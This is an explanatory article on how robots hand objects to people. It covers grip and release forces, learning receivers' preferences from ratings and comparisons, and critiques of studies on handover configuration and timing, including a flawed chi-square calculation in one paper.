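# Learning what people want from physical interaction in robot handover studies

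## What a robot must decide when it hands over an object

An object handover is a joint action in which a giver transfers an object to a receiver. Engineers would like robots to hand things to people, such as a glass of water to a patient or a tool to a mechanic lying under a car. A robot giver has to decide many details that a human giver settles by habit, such as where to hold the object, when to offer it and how hard to grip it. Receivers differ in what they like, and since the early 2010s researchers have tried to make robots learn these preferences from them.

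*Object Handovers* (Ortenzi, Cosgun and colleagues, 2020), a survey of the field, divides a handover at the moment the receiver's hand first touches the object. Communication, grasping and carrying come before that touch, and the physical handover lasts from the touch until the giver has let go completely. *Toward Seamless Human–Robot Handovers* (Strabala, Lee and colleagues, 2013) notes that the partners must also agree on what will change hands, when and where, and that much of this agreement happens without words. A handover is also commonly divided into stages of approach, signalling and transfer, which may overlap.

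### A mug, from approach to release

A robot handing over an object must first decide how to grasp it, because the receiver can only take hold of whatever the gripper leaves free. If the robot holds a mug of hot coffee by the handle, the person has to take the hot side. According to Ortenzi and colleagues, human givers consider which part of the object the receiver will need and adapt their own grasp to it. Some also turn the object to make it easier to take. Strabala and colleagues watched five pairs of people pass household objects, and givers did this in 30% of the handovers with a newspaper, book, cup or pot, for example by rotating a cup so that the receiver could grab the handle.

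The robot must also choose how far away to stop, how high to hold the mug and at what angle. In *Human Preferences for Robot-Human Hand-over Configurations*, Cakmak, Srinivasa and colleagues (2011) define the handover configuration by the robot's grasp on the object, the posture of its arm and the position of its base relative to the receiver. Together these determine the mug's position and orientation at the moment of transfer. Speed is a separate choice, and the findings on it are mixed. Ortenzi and colleagues cite work in which slower motion put less stress on receivers, and another study in which speed seemed to matter more to receivers than the robot's spatial accuracy.

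The robot signals to tell the person that the mug is for them and that they can take it now. In an online survey that Strabala and colleagues describe, 50 people labelled still images of a robot holding a bottle in 15 poses. They labelled only four poses as handing over more often than as any other action. These were the only poses with an extended arm. The robot must also decide when to extend its arm. Human givers usually began reaching before they had stopped walking, but held back if the receiver was not paying attention.

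*Data-driven Grip Force Variation in Robot-Human Handovers* (2023) puts the average handover between two people at about 500 milliseconds. Once a person touches the mug a robot is holding, the robot has to decide in about that time how tightly to hold on, how far to give way when the person pulls, and when to open its fingers. The mug may fall if the robot lets go too early, and a late release leaves the two pulling against each other.

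### The forces between the two hands

Grip force is how hard the fingers squeeze the object. Load force is the part of the object's weight and pull that one partner's hand carries. In *Passer Kinematic Cues for Object Weight Prediction in a Simulated Robot-Human Handover*, Günter, Figueredo and colleagues (2024) measure grip force at right angles to the object's surface and load force vertically.

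A 350-gram mug weighs about 3.4 newtons (N), so a robot holding it alone carries a load force of 3.4 N. Two fingers press on it from opposite sides, and friction lets each finger support weight in proportion to how hard it presses. With a friction coefficient of 0.5, each finger must press with at least 3.4 N or the mug slides. Any extra force is a safety margin. Once the receiver carries half the weight, the robot's load force and the minimum force per finger both drop to 1.7 N.

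A human giver's grip force falls roughly linearly with their load force, except when one partner carries almost nothing. Some robot controllers copy this pattern by setting grip to a multiple of the load plus a fixed reserve. The receiver tends to secure the object before lifting it. In the recordings of *A Multimodal Data Set of Human Handovers with Design Implications* (2023), the receiver's grip became stronger than the giver's before the weight shifted to the receiver. Ortenzi and colleagues conclude from such force measurements that the giver keeps the object safe while the receiver sets the timing.

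The release threshold is the force the receiver must apply before the robot lets go. Li, Shao and Hsu (2026), in *Active Contact Sensing for Robust Robot-to-Human Object Handover*, tested two common rules with 12 blindfolded people and 30 objects. The first rule opened the gripper as soon as it sensed more than 1 N of force from the person, about the weight of a small apple. It succeeded in 67.5% of handovers and often failed because a mere touch triggered it. The second rule opened the gripper when the sensed load fell below 20% of the object's weight, which for the mug means the receiver must lift with about 2.7 N. It succeeded in 65% of handovers, but dropped some light objects and held some heavy ones until people gave up. Li and colleagues' method succeeded in 97.5%. The robot nudges the object up and down and releases it only when the hand resists in both directions, which a stray touch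 from below does not do.

Stiffness is how strongly the arm resists being pushed away from its planned path, as a spring would. Moved 2 centimetres, an arm with a stiffness of 500 newtons per metre pushes back with 10 N, and an arm with a stiffness of 100 pushes back with 2 N. An arm with low stiffness, called compliant, is gentler in a collision and lets the person turn the mug to suit their hand. But it also has to be moved further before it releases the mug. To reach a release threshold of 2.7 N, the receiver lifts the mug about half a centimetre against the stiffer arm and nearly 3 centimetres against the compliant one. With the gripper still attached over that longer distance, they may conclude that the robot will not let go. The settings therefore have to suit one another as well as the person, and in *Learning Dynamic Robot-to-Human Object Handover from Human Feedback*, Kupcsik, Hsu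 and Lee (2016) have a robot tune seven of them together.

### Why a completed transfer settles so little

The goal of getting the mug from gripper to hand rules out very few of these choices. Cakmak and colleagues point out that there are infinitely many ways to achieve it. Even if the robot faces away from the receiver, who then has to walk around it to take the mug, the handover can still work. The robot therefore needs a criterion other than success to rank the alternatives.

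In practice, a handover method can succeed more often without people liking it more. After each set of trials, Li and colleagues asked their participants about workload and usability on scales from 0 to 100. The probing method led by 30 percentage points on success, but the crude 1 N rule scored slightly better on workload (28.9 against 34.6, where lower is better) and usability (67.9 against 63.5). With 12 participants, those gaps may be noise, and Li and colleagues treat the methods as comparable. One participant complained that the robot sometimes took too long to check.

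Zhang, Dhafer and colleagues (2026), in *R2HandoverSim*, compared four methods of choosing the handover pose, first in simulation and then with 30 people. The method with the second-highest success rate in simulation was rated lowest for comfort and perceived safety, partly because it failed most often on the real robot. Across the four methods, comfort ratings followed the same order as real success rates, but naturalness ratings did not. A method that offered every object by a fixed orientation rule succeeded slightly more often than the least comfortable method (60.0% against 56.7%), but people found it less natural (2.5 against 2.9 out of 5). Zhang and colleagues attribute this to how often people had to twist their wrists to take hold of the object.

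### A score the robot has to learn

A reward function is a rule that gives each possible handover a score, which the robot then tries to raise. A programmer could write one by hand, subtracting a point for every second the person waits, every newton they have to pull, and every ten centimetres they have to reach. But nobody knows how many newtons of pull are as bad as a second of waiting for the person receiving the object. The robot also loses no points for anything the programmer forgets to include, so under this rule it could offer a cup of coffee upside down without penalty.

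Kupcsik and colleagues call this kind of handcrafting tedious and error-prone, and see no clear measure of what makes a handover fluid. The alternative is to present people with a limited number of handovers, record their responses, and look for the scores that best explain those responses. Each handover or set of handovers presented this way is a query. The robot uses the responses to estimate scores for untried handovers, then picks the setting with the highest estimate. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) extends the idea by treating even a hand-written reward function as evidence of what the person wants, alongside demonstrations, comparisons and the push someone gives a robot arm that is in the way.

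### What people say, what they choose, what their bodies do

Stated preferences are what people say they prefer in ratings, questionnaires and answers to questions such as whether this handover was better than the last. A rating out of ten carries more information than a comparison, as Kupcsik and colleagues note, but a comparison is usually easier to give. To learn from ratings, researchers must assume that a seven means the same thing late in the session as it did at the start and, if they pool participants, that it means the same thing for different people. Comparisons don't need a common scale, but the person must remember the previous handover well enough to judge it and must be reacting to the setting that changed.

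People also reveal preferences without being asked. Someone who takes a mug by its handle when the body was just as easy to reach has shown something about what they find comfortable, and some researchers infer preferences from such choices among reachable grasps. This inference depends on knowing which other grasps were available. Jeon and colleagues warn that the robot may get these options wrong when they are implicit. If the gripper blocks the handle and the robot does not detect this, it will interpret a hand on the rim as a dislike of handles.

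Researchers use bodily signs such as posture, reaction time, heart rate, skin conductance and muscle activity as proxies for a person's preferences, because a robot can measure them during every handover without interrupting anyone. A sign is evidence of preference only if it changes with comfort and not much else. But reaction time also shortens with practice, and a person's pulse may rise because they have just crossed the room.

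### From noisy choices to scores

People do not respond to the same query in the same way every time. Most of the methods that learn from comparisons therefore rest on a noisy-choice model, which assumes that people usually, but not always, choose the option they value more. If *u_A* and *u_B* are the values a person places on handovers A and B, the standard version gives the probability of choosing A as

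P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u_A − u_B)))

If two handovers have equal values, the person has a 50% chance of choosing either one. The chance of choosing the better one is 73% if the values differ by 1, 88% if they differ by 2 and 95% if they differ by 3. Adding ten points to every handover changes nothing, because only the differences matter. Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model. Kupcsik and colleagues use a similar model, with the bell curve's cumulative probability in place of the formula above. Jeon and colleagues multiply the values by a factor that expresses how consistent the person is. When the factor is zero, the person picks at random, and when it is large, they almost always pick the better option. Their version also covers more than two options. Suppose a mug with the handle towards the receiver is worth 2, one with the handle sideways 1, and one with the handle towards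 the robot 0. With a factor of 1, a person choosing among all three picks them about 67%, 24% and 9% of the time.

The robot reverses this reasoning to infer a person's preferences from their choices. Suppose it starts out undecided between two hypotheses, that the person values handle-first over handle-sideways by 1 or that they value handle-sideways over handle-first by 1. A choice of handle-first is 2.7 times as likely under the first hypothesis, so it raises that hypothesis's probability from 50% to 73%. After three such choices in a row, the probability is 95%. If the person then picks handle-sideways once, it falls to 88%. A single odd answer has a limited effect on the estimate, but a robot with many settings to learn needs many answers.

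The model can also fit badly. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that when people's choices do not follow the model, the learning procedure still returns the scores whose predictions come closest to the observed choices on the pairs people compared. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each 73% of the time. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle, and the best fit gives all three options the same score, as if the person had no preference. Pooling choices from different people can have the same effect. If half of the receivers strongly want the handle on the left and half strongly want it on the right, their combined choices split evenly, and the robot learns that the side makes no difference.

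One sensible default for handing over a mug is to hold it upright at torso height, about midway between the partners, with the handle free and turned towards the receiver, and to let go once the person carries most of the weight. Many people would be content with that. The test for any learned preference is therefore whether it suits the particular person better than such a default in a real handover. Experiments can fall short of this test in several ways. Researchers may try the learned setting only in pictures or simulation, where nobody feels the pull of the gripper. They may report an average that hides the people who liked the old setting better. They may also compare the learned setting only with the one that learning started from, rather than with a sensible default.

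## Where to hold the object, learned from positions people chose on a screen

Researchers can collect opinions about handover configurations from people who never take anything from a robot, because a picture can show an object's height and angle. It can't show how hard a gripper holds on. Cakmak and colleagues collected opinions this way for HERB, a home-assistance robot with two arms and three-fingered hands. They then had HERB hand over a real plate, notebook, drink bottle, shaker and mug to see whether other people liked the configurations it had learned.

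### Learning from good and bad examples

Ten people first stood in front of HERB to get a sense of its size, and looked at the five objects. They then posed a simulated HERB with eight sliders. Six set the object's position and rotation, one set the robot's distance from the receiver, and one picked a grasp from the 10 to 20 available for that object. Positions changed in steps of 10 centimetres and rotations in steps of 45 degrees. Each person made four good and four bad configurations for each object, which gave HERB 40 of each kind per object. The researchers told participants that the receiver was right-handed. Participants were therefore judging a handover to somebody else, and they did not physically reach for the object on the screen.

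HERB scores a new configuration by comparing it with all of these examples:

score = (average similarity to the good examples) / (average similarity to the bad examples)

The similarity of two configurations is the average of three parts and runs from 0 to 1. The first part compares the object's pose (its position and rotation), and the second compares the robot's distance from the receiver. Each of these equals 1 minus the difference between the two configurations, as a fraction of the largest difference between any two examples. The third part is 1 if the grasps are identical and 0 otherwise. Suppose a new way of offering the mug scores 0.9 on pose and 0.6 on distance when compared with a good example. The overall similarity is 0.83 if the grasp is the same and 0.5 if it differs, even by a slight movement of the fingers.

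Because the score is a ratio, the bad examples can determine which configuration HERB chooses. A configuration with an average similarity of 0.8 to the good examples and 0.5 to the bad ones scores 1.6. One with averages of 0.6 and 0.3 scores 2, so HERB would choose it even though it is less similar to the good examples. The rule also pools everyone's examples and produces one configuration per object for all receivers. It has no term for whether the receiver can reach the object, so reach affects the score only to the extent that people considered it when they set the sliders.

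In a later summary, Strabala and colleagues, from the same research group, wrote that HERB instead learned by taking the median of the good examples for each variable. For a single slider, the two descriptions nearly agree, because the median is also the value with the highest average similarity to the good examples. But a median does not use the bad examples, and it could not sensibly select a grasp, because the grasps are numbered database entries with no meaningful order. It is therefore uncertain how much the bad examples contributed to the configurations HERB used.

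### The rival planner

The competing configurations came from a planner that relied on a kinematic model instead of people's opinions. The model was a jointed figure, 162 cm tall, that shows which positions a person's arm and hand can get into. For each possible position and rotation of the object, the planner counted the combinations of grasp and arm posture that let the figure take the object without moving its feet or body. It chose the position and rotation with the highest count. It then chose the grasp and distance that left HERB the most arm postures, and from those postures it took the one furthest from the limits of HERB's joints.

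The count gives a strained reach the same weight as an easy one, so an object pose that allows thirty awkward ways of taking the object scores higher than one that allows ten comfortable ways. Cakmak and colleagues wanted a solution that accounted for human anatomy to compare with one that accounted for opinions, and were not trying to build the best possible planner.

### What people preferred on the screen

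The good examples clustered around a few positions and orientations, which Cakmak and colleagues took as a sign that people share an idea of a good handover. Many showed the object in its default orientation, the way people most often see it in daily life. The plate lay flat in 85% of the good examples and 20% of the bad ones. The figures for the mug were lower, at 36% and 10%, partly because an upright mug counted as default only if its handle was on the right.

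The same ten people then looked at 61 pairs of still images and clicked on the configuration they preferred in each. They chose a high position over a low one 86% of the time, near over far 74%, the default orientation over a different one 84%, and left over right 90%. The simulation covered only the area in front of the receiver's right hand, so an object further left was closer to the middle of the receiver's view. Cakmak and colleagues suggest that people may have wanted the object to be easy to see as well as to reach.

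Many of these pairs compared the two ends of a slider. The 86% for height therefore shows that people preferred the top of the range to the bottom, but they might have liked chest height better than either.

The strongest of the main preferences was for the robot to extend its arm. When HERB's arm was at least 20% more extended in one image than in the other, people chose the more extended arm 92% of the time. The group's online survey of handover poses also supported an extended arm. But Strabala and colleagues report that the pose most often recognised as handing over in that survey, by 92% of people, had the bottle tilted towards the receiver. The orientation that makes a robot's intention clearest may therefore not be the one people like best.

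People also preferred arm postures that a human could imitate (76%), and postures in which the elbow, the wrist and the far end of the object were in order along an axis (72% to 100%, depending on the axis). Cakmak and colleagues defined these properties to capture such preferences, so the percentages describe the 61 pairs better than they predict choices in new pairs.

The significance tests published with these percentages contain an error. A chi-square test against an even split compares the number of choices for each option with half the total. The result cannot exceed the total number of choices, even if everyone chooses the same option. All three published values exceed this limit: 730 from 190 choices for default orientation, 442.88 from 170 choices for human-like posture, and 152.08 from 120 choices for order along the vertical axis. An expected count of 25 per option reproduces all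 three values exactly, but that count is correct only when there are 50 choices in total.

With the right expected count, the chi-square value for default orientation is about 89. That would still be overwhelming evidence if 190 people had made one choice each, but ten people made 19 choices each, so the percentages are a better guide than the chi-square values.

### The test with the real robot

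Another ten people, all right-handed, then received the objects from HERB itself. Each stood on a marked square while HERB turned to face them, drove up, asked them to take the object and opened its hand when it sensed a pull. HERB delivered every object twice in a row, once in the learned configuration and once in the planned one, in random order. After each pair, participants said which handover they preferred, which looked more natural, which made the object easier to take and which was more appropriate.

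Participants preferred the learned configuration in 62% of the comparisons (p=.09). They found it more natural in 64% (p=.05), more appropriate in 62% (p=.09), and easier to take in only 54% (27 to 23, p=.57). Cakmak and colleagues conclude that users preferred the learned configurations in all aspects, including practicality, but the split on ease of taking could easily arise if people had no preference. Later papers tend to leave out the uncertainty. For example, *Optometrist's Algorithm for Personalizing Robot-Human Handovers* (Gupte, Suissa and Edan, 2023) cites the study as showing that participants preferred the learned configurations.

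A p-value of .09 means that, if people had no preference, a split at least this uneven would turn up 9% of the time. The calculation treats the 50 comparisons as independent, but they came from ten people who judged five objects each. Someone who dislikes the look of a bent robot arm will probably dislike it with both the bottle and the plate. If one person's answers about different objects have a correlation of just 0.2, the 50 answers carry about as much information as 28 independent ones, and the p-value for naturalness rises from .05 to about .14. The researchers also asked four questions, which made it more likely that at least one would produce a low p-value by chance.

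The procedure may also have favoured looks over comfort. Before the trials, the experimenter read out the four questions and told participants to pay attention to the object's position and orientation and to the robot's arm. Participants put each object on a tray behind them and never used it, so the study did not test whether the mug arrived in a good position for drinking.

The comparison also leaves out a simple rule to hold objects upright and close. People's good examples were mostly near, upright and within view, and a programmer could have specified that without collecting any data. The learned configurations beat a planner that sometimes tilted plates and turned mugs over, but that doesn't show they would beat the simple rule.

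### Preferred and reachable

Cakmak and colleagues also counted three signs of awkward reaching in videos of the handovers: bending forward, stepping forward, and taking the object with a fully extended arm. They found 36 instances for the learned configurations and 28 for the planned ones. Together with the survey, this suggests that people prefer the handovers that make them reach further, though the results for each object show how much this depends on one or two objects.

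| Object | Good examples the model could reach | People who preferred the learned configuration (of 10) | People who found it easier to take (of 10) | Awkward reaches, learned | Awkward reaches, planned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 83% | 7 | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| Mug | 63% | 8 | 7 | 1 | 5 |
| Notebook | 53% | 4 | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| Plate | 93% | 6 | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| Shaker | 40% | 6 | 6 | 19 | 13 |

The shaker accounts for six of the eight extra awkward reaches, though some participants said its two configurations were "almost the same". Without the shaker, the count is 17 to 15. For the mug, the notebook and the plate, most people preferred whichever configuration caused fewer awkward reaches. One participant who took the notebook in its planned configuration said she had not needed to stretch as far. The bottle was the only object for which people's preferences clearly conflicted with the number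 of awkward reaches. Seven out of ten people preferred the learned configuration, although it caused six awkward reaches against two, and the ten split evenly on which was easier to take.

The risk of such a conflict was already in the examples. Across the five objects, the model could reach only about two thirds of the configurations that people had labelled good, and for the shaker it could reach 40%. The model could take the object in only 38% of the bad examples, so people did have some sense of reach. They usually put the object in a reachable place, but often at an angle where the model could not grasp it. On a screen, a wrong height or distance is easier to notice than a wrist that would have to bend too far.

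### The mug and the tall participant

The planner presented the mug upside down with the handle towards the receiver because that pose offered the most ways of taking it. The planner had no information about what people do with mugs, and its model assumed that they would use any comfortable grip and carry the mug off in the same orientation. Some participants instead used a more awkward grip so that they could turn it upright. In the learned configuration the mug was upright, and six of the ten participants remarked that the handle was in the right place. Newer systems take the receiver's intended use into account. In *Reactive Task-Oriented Robot-Human Handovers via Generative Hypothesis Selection* (2026), for example, the robot chooses the object's orientation to suit the receiver's next task.

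For the mug, the learned configuration was better on looks and reach. Neither method did well for one participant who was 192 cm tall, compared with an average of 175.5 cm. This person bent forward in all ten handovers, accounting for 10 of the study's 32 bends. The planner's model was 30 cm shorter than this participant. The learned configurations also didn't suit this person's height, because they came from pooled examples and offered each object at one fixed height.

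More examples of the same kind would not have helped the tall participant, because a larger pool still produces one position for everybody. The planner could have adapted more easily by repeating its count with a taller figure. Adjusting for height doesn't require learning a person's preferences, since a robot could measure the receiver's height and raise the object before asking any questions. But two people of the same height may still find different arm postures comfortable. In *Learning Human Ergonomic Preferences for Handovers*, Bestick, Pandya and colleagues have a robot estimate these individual preferences from the way someone takes objects.

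### How well a screen predicts a real handover

Researchers often get similar answers from screens and from real robots when the question doesn't depend on reach. In the pilot study *Comparing human robot interaction scenarios using live and video based methods*, people watched a robot fetch an object from different directions, live and on video, and their preferences in the two settings showed moderate to high agreement. In *Comparing the Consistency of User Studies Conducted in Simulations and Laboratory Settings*, Hümmer, Riedelbauch and Henrich (2024) had 29 people assemble parts alongside a robot, either in a browser or in a laboratory. The two groups made consistent decisions about the assembly. But the browser group moved the parts with a mouse, so a part at the far edge of the table took no extra effort to reach.

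Judgements about a robot's movement near a person seem less stable. In *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback*, de Heuvel, Marta and colleagues (2025) showed 31 people the same 25 pairs of robot drives in virtual reality, in a video from above and in a first-person video. People's choices matched between any two of these displays only 67% to 69% of the time.

Part of this disagreement is probably ordinary inconsistency. Under the noisy-choice model, someone who picks the option they value more 81% of the time would repeat their answer in only 69% of cases, even if the display stayed the same. De Heuvel and colleagues did not show anyone the same pair twice in one display, so they cannot separate this inconsistency from the effect of changing the display. The changes did follow a pattern, however, with people tending to favour shorter, straighter paths on video than in virtual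 reality, which sometimes brought the robot closer to the person.

If screens make closeness seem more acceptable, HERB's examples may have placed objects too near. But the evidence on distance is mixed. *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) cites an earlier study in which people let a real robot come closer than a virtual one. In Gupte and colleagues' study, 30 seated people working with a real robot arm also moved the handover nearer than its starting point, though most stopped short of the closest settings. But they moved it lower, whereas HERB's participants had preferred high positions to low ones. The two studies used different ranges of height, and a seated person may want an object lower than a standing person does, so the results don't contradict each other, but they do show that a height learned in one situation may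 be wrong in another.

Researchers can also collect examples from physical handovers, where the receiver feels what the reach is like. *Characterization of handover orientations used by humans* (Chan, Pan and colleagues, 2015) measured how people handed each other twenty common objects, and found that givers did not always choose the orientation that suited the receiver. A robot that copied these givers would also learn the orientations that didn't suit the receiver, so someone may still need to mark which examples are good. In *Studying How Object Handoff Orientations Relate to Subject Preferences on Handover*, 32 people in 96 pairings passed each other objects from a set of 204. After a handover, the participants rated their comfort, and the receiver demonstrated the handover they would have preferred.

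## When to deliver the object and who sets the pace

A robot can choose the height and angle of a mug before a handover begins, but the right moment to offer it depends on what the receiver is doing. *Adaptive Coordination Strategies for Human-Robot Handovers* (Huang, Cakmak and Mutlu, 2015) studied this timing with people unloading a dish rack. The researchers recorded how human givers adjust to a busy receiver, turned these adjustments into rules for a robot arm, and compared the arm with two simpler robots.

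### How people hand dishes to a busy partner

Eight pairs of people, nearly all strangers to each other, emptied a drying rack. The giver picked up plates and cups and handed them to the receiver, who put them on a shelf. Each pair did this task once on its own and once while the receiver also had to match the pattern on each item to a particular place. A depth camera tracked both partners' joints, and the researchers labelled what each person was doing at every moment. The receiver might be taking an item, bringing it back towards the body, placing it on the shelf or standing idle.

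With the extra task, receivers took longer to bring items back and place them. Givers responded by moving their hands more slowly and, if that wasn't enough, by stopping. They stopped 79 times in 96 trials. In 35 of these pauses, the giver was holding the next item in front of their own body. In 24 they had not yet reached for it, and in 17 they had reached for it but not picked it up. Givers waited with the item held out to the receiver only 3 times.

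### Three rules for the robot

The adaptive robot watches the receiver with the same kind of camera. About twenty times a second, it compares the receiver's arm position and hand speed with the labelled recordings, finds the 35 most similar moments, and assumes the receiver is doing what most of those moments show. Huang and colleagues tested this method on pairs whose recordings it had not seen, and it was right 85% of the time, or 92% if it skipped its least certain guesses.

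Before each handover, the robot picks a waiting place at random, favouring the places where human givers had waited most often. It then moves at normal speed unless the person spends more than 1.36 seconds bringing back or placing the previous item. In that case, the robot treats the person as busy and slows down, or stops if it has reached its waiting place, until the person moves on. The threshold is the average time that receivers without the extra task took to put an item away.

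The robot learned its timing from what givers did. Nobody asked the receivers when they wanted the next plate, and the threshold is the same for everyone, including people who are simply slow.

Huang and colleagues compared this robot with a proactive one and a reactive one. The proactive robot fetched the next item as soon as it had handed over the last, and held it out whether or not the person was ready. The reactive robot started fetching the next item only after the person had put the last one away and was standing idle.

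### Faster work, lower ratings

Twenty-four people worked with all three robots, once in an easy version of the task and once in a hard one. In each round the robot passed them four plates and two cups. In the hard version, every item had an arithmetic problem on it, such as 7 × 2 − 2 + 6 ÷ 3 − 9 + 2 × 8 ÷ 4, and the answer (here, 9) determined where the item went on the shelf.

The researchers measured how long each round took, how much of that time both partners were moving, and how long each was idle. Overlapping movement and idle time are common measures of fluency, meaning how well the partners coordinate their actions. Participants also rated fluency and the robot's intelligence, awareness and patience on seven-point scales.

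In the easy version, the three robots did not differ significantly on any measure. People could put a dish away faster than the arm could fetch the next one, so they spent much of the round waiting, whichever rule the arm followed. In the hard version, the proactive robot did best on the objective measures of team fluency, followed by the adaptive robot and then the reactive one. But people rated the proactive robot lowest on all four scales, including fluency, and rated the other two about equally.

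One participant described holding a plate while still working on the problem and "feeling like I have to pick up the next plate". Huang and colleagues suspect that this pressure explains the proactive robot's low ratings. Their recordings of human pairs fit this explanation, because human givers almost never waited with an arm out as the proactive robot did. The adaptive robot also began fetching early, but it could wait with the plate further back, and its ratings did not suffer. Another participant called the reactive robot "almost too slow", because they would finish the arithmetic and then have to wait for a plate.

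The adaptive robot looks like the best compromise, but that is based on an average over 24 people, some of whom may have preferred the fastest robot despite the pressure. The adaptive and reactive robots' ratings did not differ significantly, but this doesn't prove that people liked them equally.

### Learning one person's pace

A robot can replace the shared threshold with an estimate for each person. In *Predictive Mechanisms increase Efficiency in Robot-supported Assemblies*, Huber, Lenz and colleagues had 37 people bolt cubes into towers while a robot handed them the cubes. The robot started from the average assembly times of an earlier group. After every step, it updated its estimate of how long that person needed, allowing for the number of bolts.

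Building a tower took 45 seconds with the robot that learned when each person would be ready for a cube, 57 to 59 seconds when the robot delivered at fixed intervals, and 62 seconds when it waited for the person to reach out. Participants also filled in a workload questionnaire, but Huber and colleagues did not analyse it in this study. It remains unknown whether participants liked the learned timing.

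Some of them may have felt hurried. People finished towers faster with this robot than an earlier group had alone, even though the earlier group always had the next cube within reach. Huber and colleagues suggest that participants may have treated the robot as a competitor. Different people took part in the two experiments, so the gap may have other causes.

### Help that doesn't need a free hand

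People often like a robot to act first when they don't have to take anything from it. In *Initiative in Robot Assistance during Collaborative Task Execution* (Baraglia, Cakmak and colleagues, 2016), 18 people arranged objects on a tray with a robot that placed its share of the objects itself. Thirteen preferred the robot to help whenever it could, four preferred to ask for help, and one preferred the robot to step in only when it detected a delay or difficulty.

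Arreghini, Iani and colleagues (2026) found a similar split in *Exploring Human-Robot Collaboration*, in which 18 people built a tower of coloured bricks from memory. Twelve preferred a robot that fetched distant bricks unprompted, five preferred one that fetched them on request, and one preferred working alone, which was the fastest of the three.

In the tray study, 72% of participants ranked the proactive robot first, which is not really different from the 67% in the brick study. The tray study's participants preferred controlling the timing themselves only over having the robot wait for signs of trouble. Arreghini and colleagues describe these participants as preferring to control the timing, and partly attribute the difference from their own result to the heavier mental load of their own task, but the rankings show no real difference to explain.

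With the dish rack, the proactive robot's help was no use until the person freed a hand, whereas a robot that puts an object on a tray doesn't interrupt anyone. *Hand Over or Place On The Table?* (Phan and Cosgun, 2025) compared the two kinds of delivery directly. While 15 people played a typing game, a robot either held out a plush toy to them or put it on the table. All 15 preferred the table, rating their satisfaction at 6.7 out of 7, compared with 4.5 for the handover. Their typing performance fell by 12% to 19% with the handover.

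An early delivery may therefore be welcome as long as the person can decide when to pick the object up. The plush toy was well suited to being left on the table, because nobody needed it for the game and it could lie there indefinitely. Phan and Cosgun think handing the object over directly may still be better when the person needs it immediately.

Where the robot waits also seems to affect whether people feel rushed. In *Crafting with a Robot Assistant* (2023), Tian, He and colleagues had a hidden operator drive a robot that brought materials to 20 people building and painting birdhouses. Five participants said that a robot waiting for them, especially beside the desk, made them feel they should hurry. Four participants, possibly including some of those five, wanted it to anticipate their needs more often. The operator dealt with this by keeping the robot across the room when the wait would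 be long and bringing it to the desk when the person had nearly finished.

### A preferred delay of 3.38 seconds

Leusmann, Felder and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Preferred Robot Reaction Times for Human-Robot Handovers*, tried to find the best delay in seconds. In their experiment, the person handed a one-litre bottle to a robot arm. When a chime sounded, the person picked up the bottle and held it out, and the arm came to take it.

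The researchers trained a neural network on 1,200 recorded handovers between people, so that the robot could recognise a giver's movement from a third of a second of body positions. They then set the robot to react at five different points. On average, it started moving between 2.4 and 6.0 seconds after the chime.

Twenty people, nearly all students or doctoral researchers, made 40 handovers each. They experienced every delay in two separate blocks of four handovers, and after each block they rated the timing on a scale from too early through right to too late. Leusmann and colleagues fitted a straight line to the 200 ratings, which crossed "right" at a delay of 3.38 seconds.

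The network learned only to recognise a handover. The preferred delay came from the ratings, and it is one figure for the whole group.

The delay accounted for 28% of the variation in the ratings. The rest reflects differences between people, inconsistent answers and any nonlinear effect of the delay. A separate measure of agreement, which runs from 0 for unrelated rankings to 1 for identical ones, was 0.48 for the timing ratings. Leusmann and colleagues conclude that people share a preference for reaction speed.

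However, people can agree in this way and still have very different preferences. If one person's ideal delay is 2.5 seconds and another's is 5, both will rate a six-second delay as later than a three-second one. Their rankings match perfectly, although no single delay suits them both. To find out how much people's ideals differ, the researchers would need to fit a separate line for each person.

The other ratings don't narrow down the best delay much. Curves fitted to warmth, competence, comfort, fluency, trust and working alliance peaked between 3.3 and 4.6 seconds, but the curve for warmth was almost flat. The delay significantly affected only competence and trust, and even for these no two delays differed significantly from each other.

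The figure of 3.38 seconds also depends on measuring from the start of the chime. The person then has to react, reach for the bottle and lift it, and would need longer to pick up a heavy pan. The figure depends on the robot's speed too. This arm took another 4.62 seconds to reach the handover point, so it arrived 8 seconds after the chime began. If people care mainly about when the gripper arrives, an arm twice as fast should set off at about 5.7 seconds.

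Leusmann and colleagues contrast their result with a preferred reaction time of 0.43 to 0.63 seconds for people receiving objects from a robot. That range comes from *Humans adjust their grip force when passing an object*, an experiment on how soon the giver lets go after the receiver makes contact. The two figures are for different moments in a handover, so comparing them doesn't show that givers are more patient than receivers.

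### Letting the robot finish the handover

A preference about timing can be hard to separate from a preference about who does the work. In *A Virtual Mechanical Interaction Layer Enables Resilient Human-to-Robot Object Handovers*, Faris, Tadeja and Forni (2025) had 16 people give a cardboard box to two versions of a robot. The first followed the box when the person moved it and completed the transfer by itself. The second was slower and stopped short, so the person had to bring the box the rest of the way.

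The software steers the gripper as if springs connected it to the box. The researchers made the second version by switching off the spring that pulls the gripper in at close range. Participants tried each version with and without augmented-reality visuals, in which a headset showed where the robot intended to grasp.

| Robot | Preferred it with visuals | Preferred it without visuals |
|---|---|---|
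| Completes the transfer by itself | 7 | 5 |
| Needs the person to bring the box closer | 3 | 1 |

Twelve of the 16 participants preferred the robot that completed the transfer. They liked its responsiveness and the fact that it did most of the work. The other four liked being involved and being able to correct the robot's inaccuracies. With so few people, this split could still be chance (p=.08).

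The evidence for the visuals is weaker. Ten people preferred having them and six found them distracting (p=.45). The faster robot took significantly less time, but the four combinations did not differ significantly in questionnaire scores for workload, usability, anxiety or absorption in the task.

The second robot was both slower and less independent, so the study can't show which difference people disliked. Several participants were also unsure when to give it the box. A cooperative robot that moved as fast as the first and clearly signalled its turn might have done better.

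### Workload, warnings and practice

None of these experiments measured the same person's preferred delay in two tasks or on two days. They therefore don't show whether the preference is a stable trait, but their results give reasons to expect it to change.

The clearest reason is workload. The same 24 people rated the dish-rack robots very differently while doing arithmetic but much alike without it. The birdhouse operator also changed the timing to suit the activity, keeping the robot across the room for an average of 26 seconds during assembly and 40 seconds during painting. Those delays were the operator's judgements of what people wanted, but they suggest that one delay per person would have been wrong for at least one activity.

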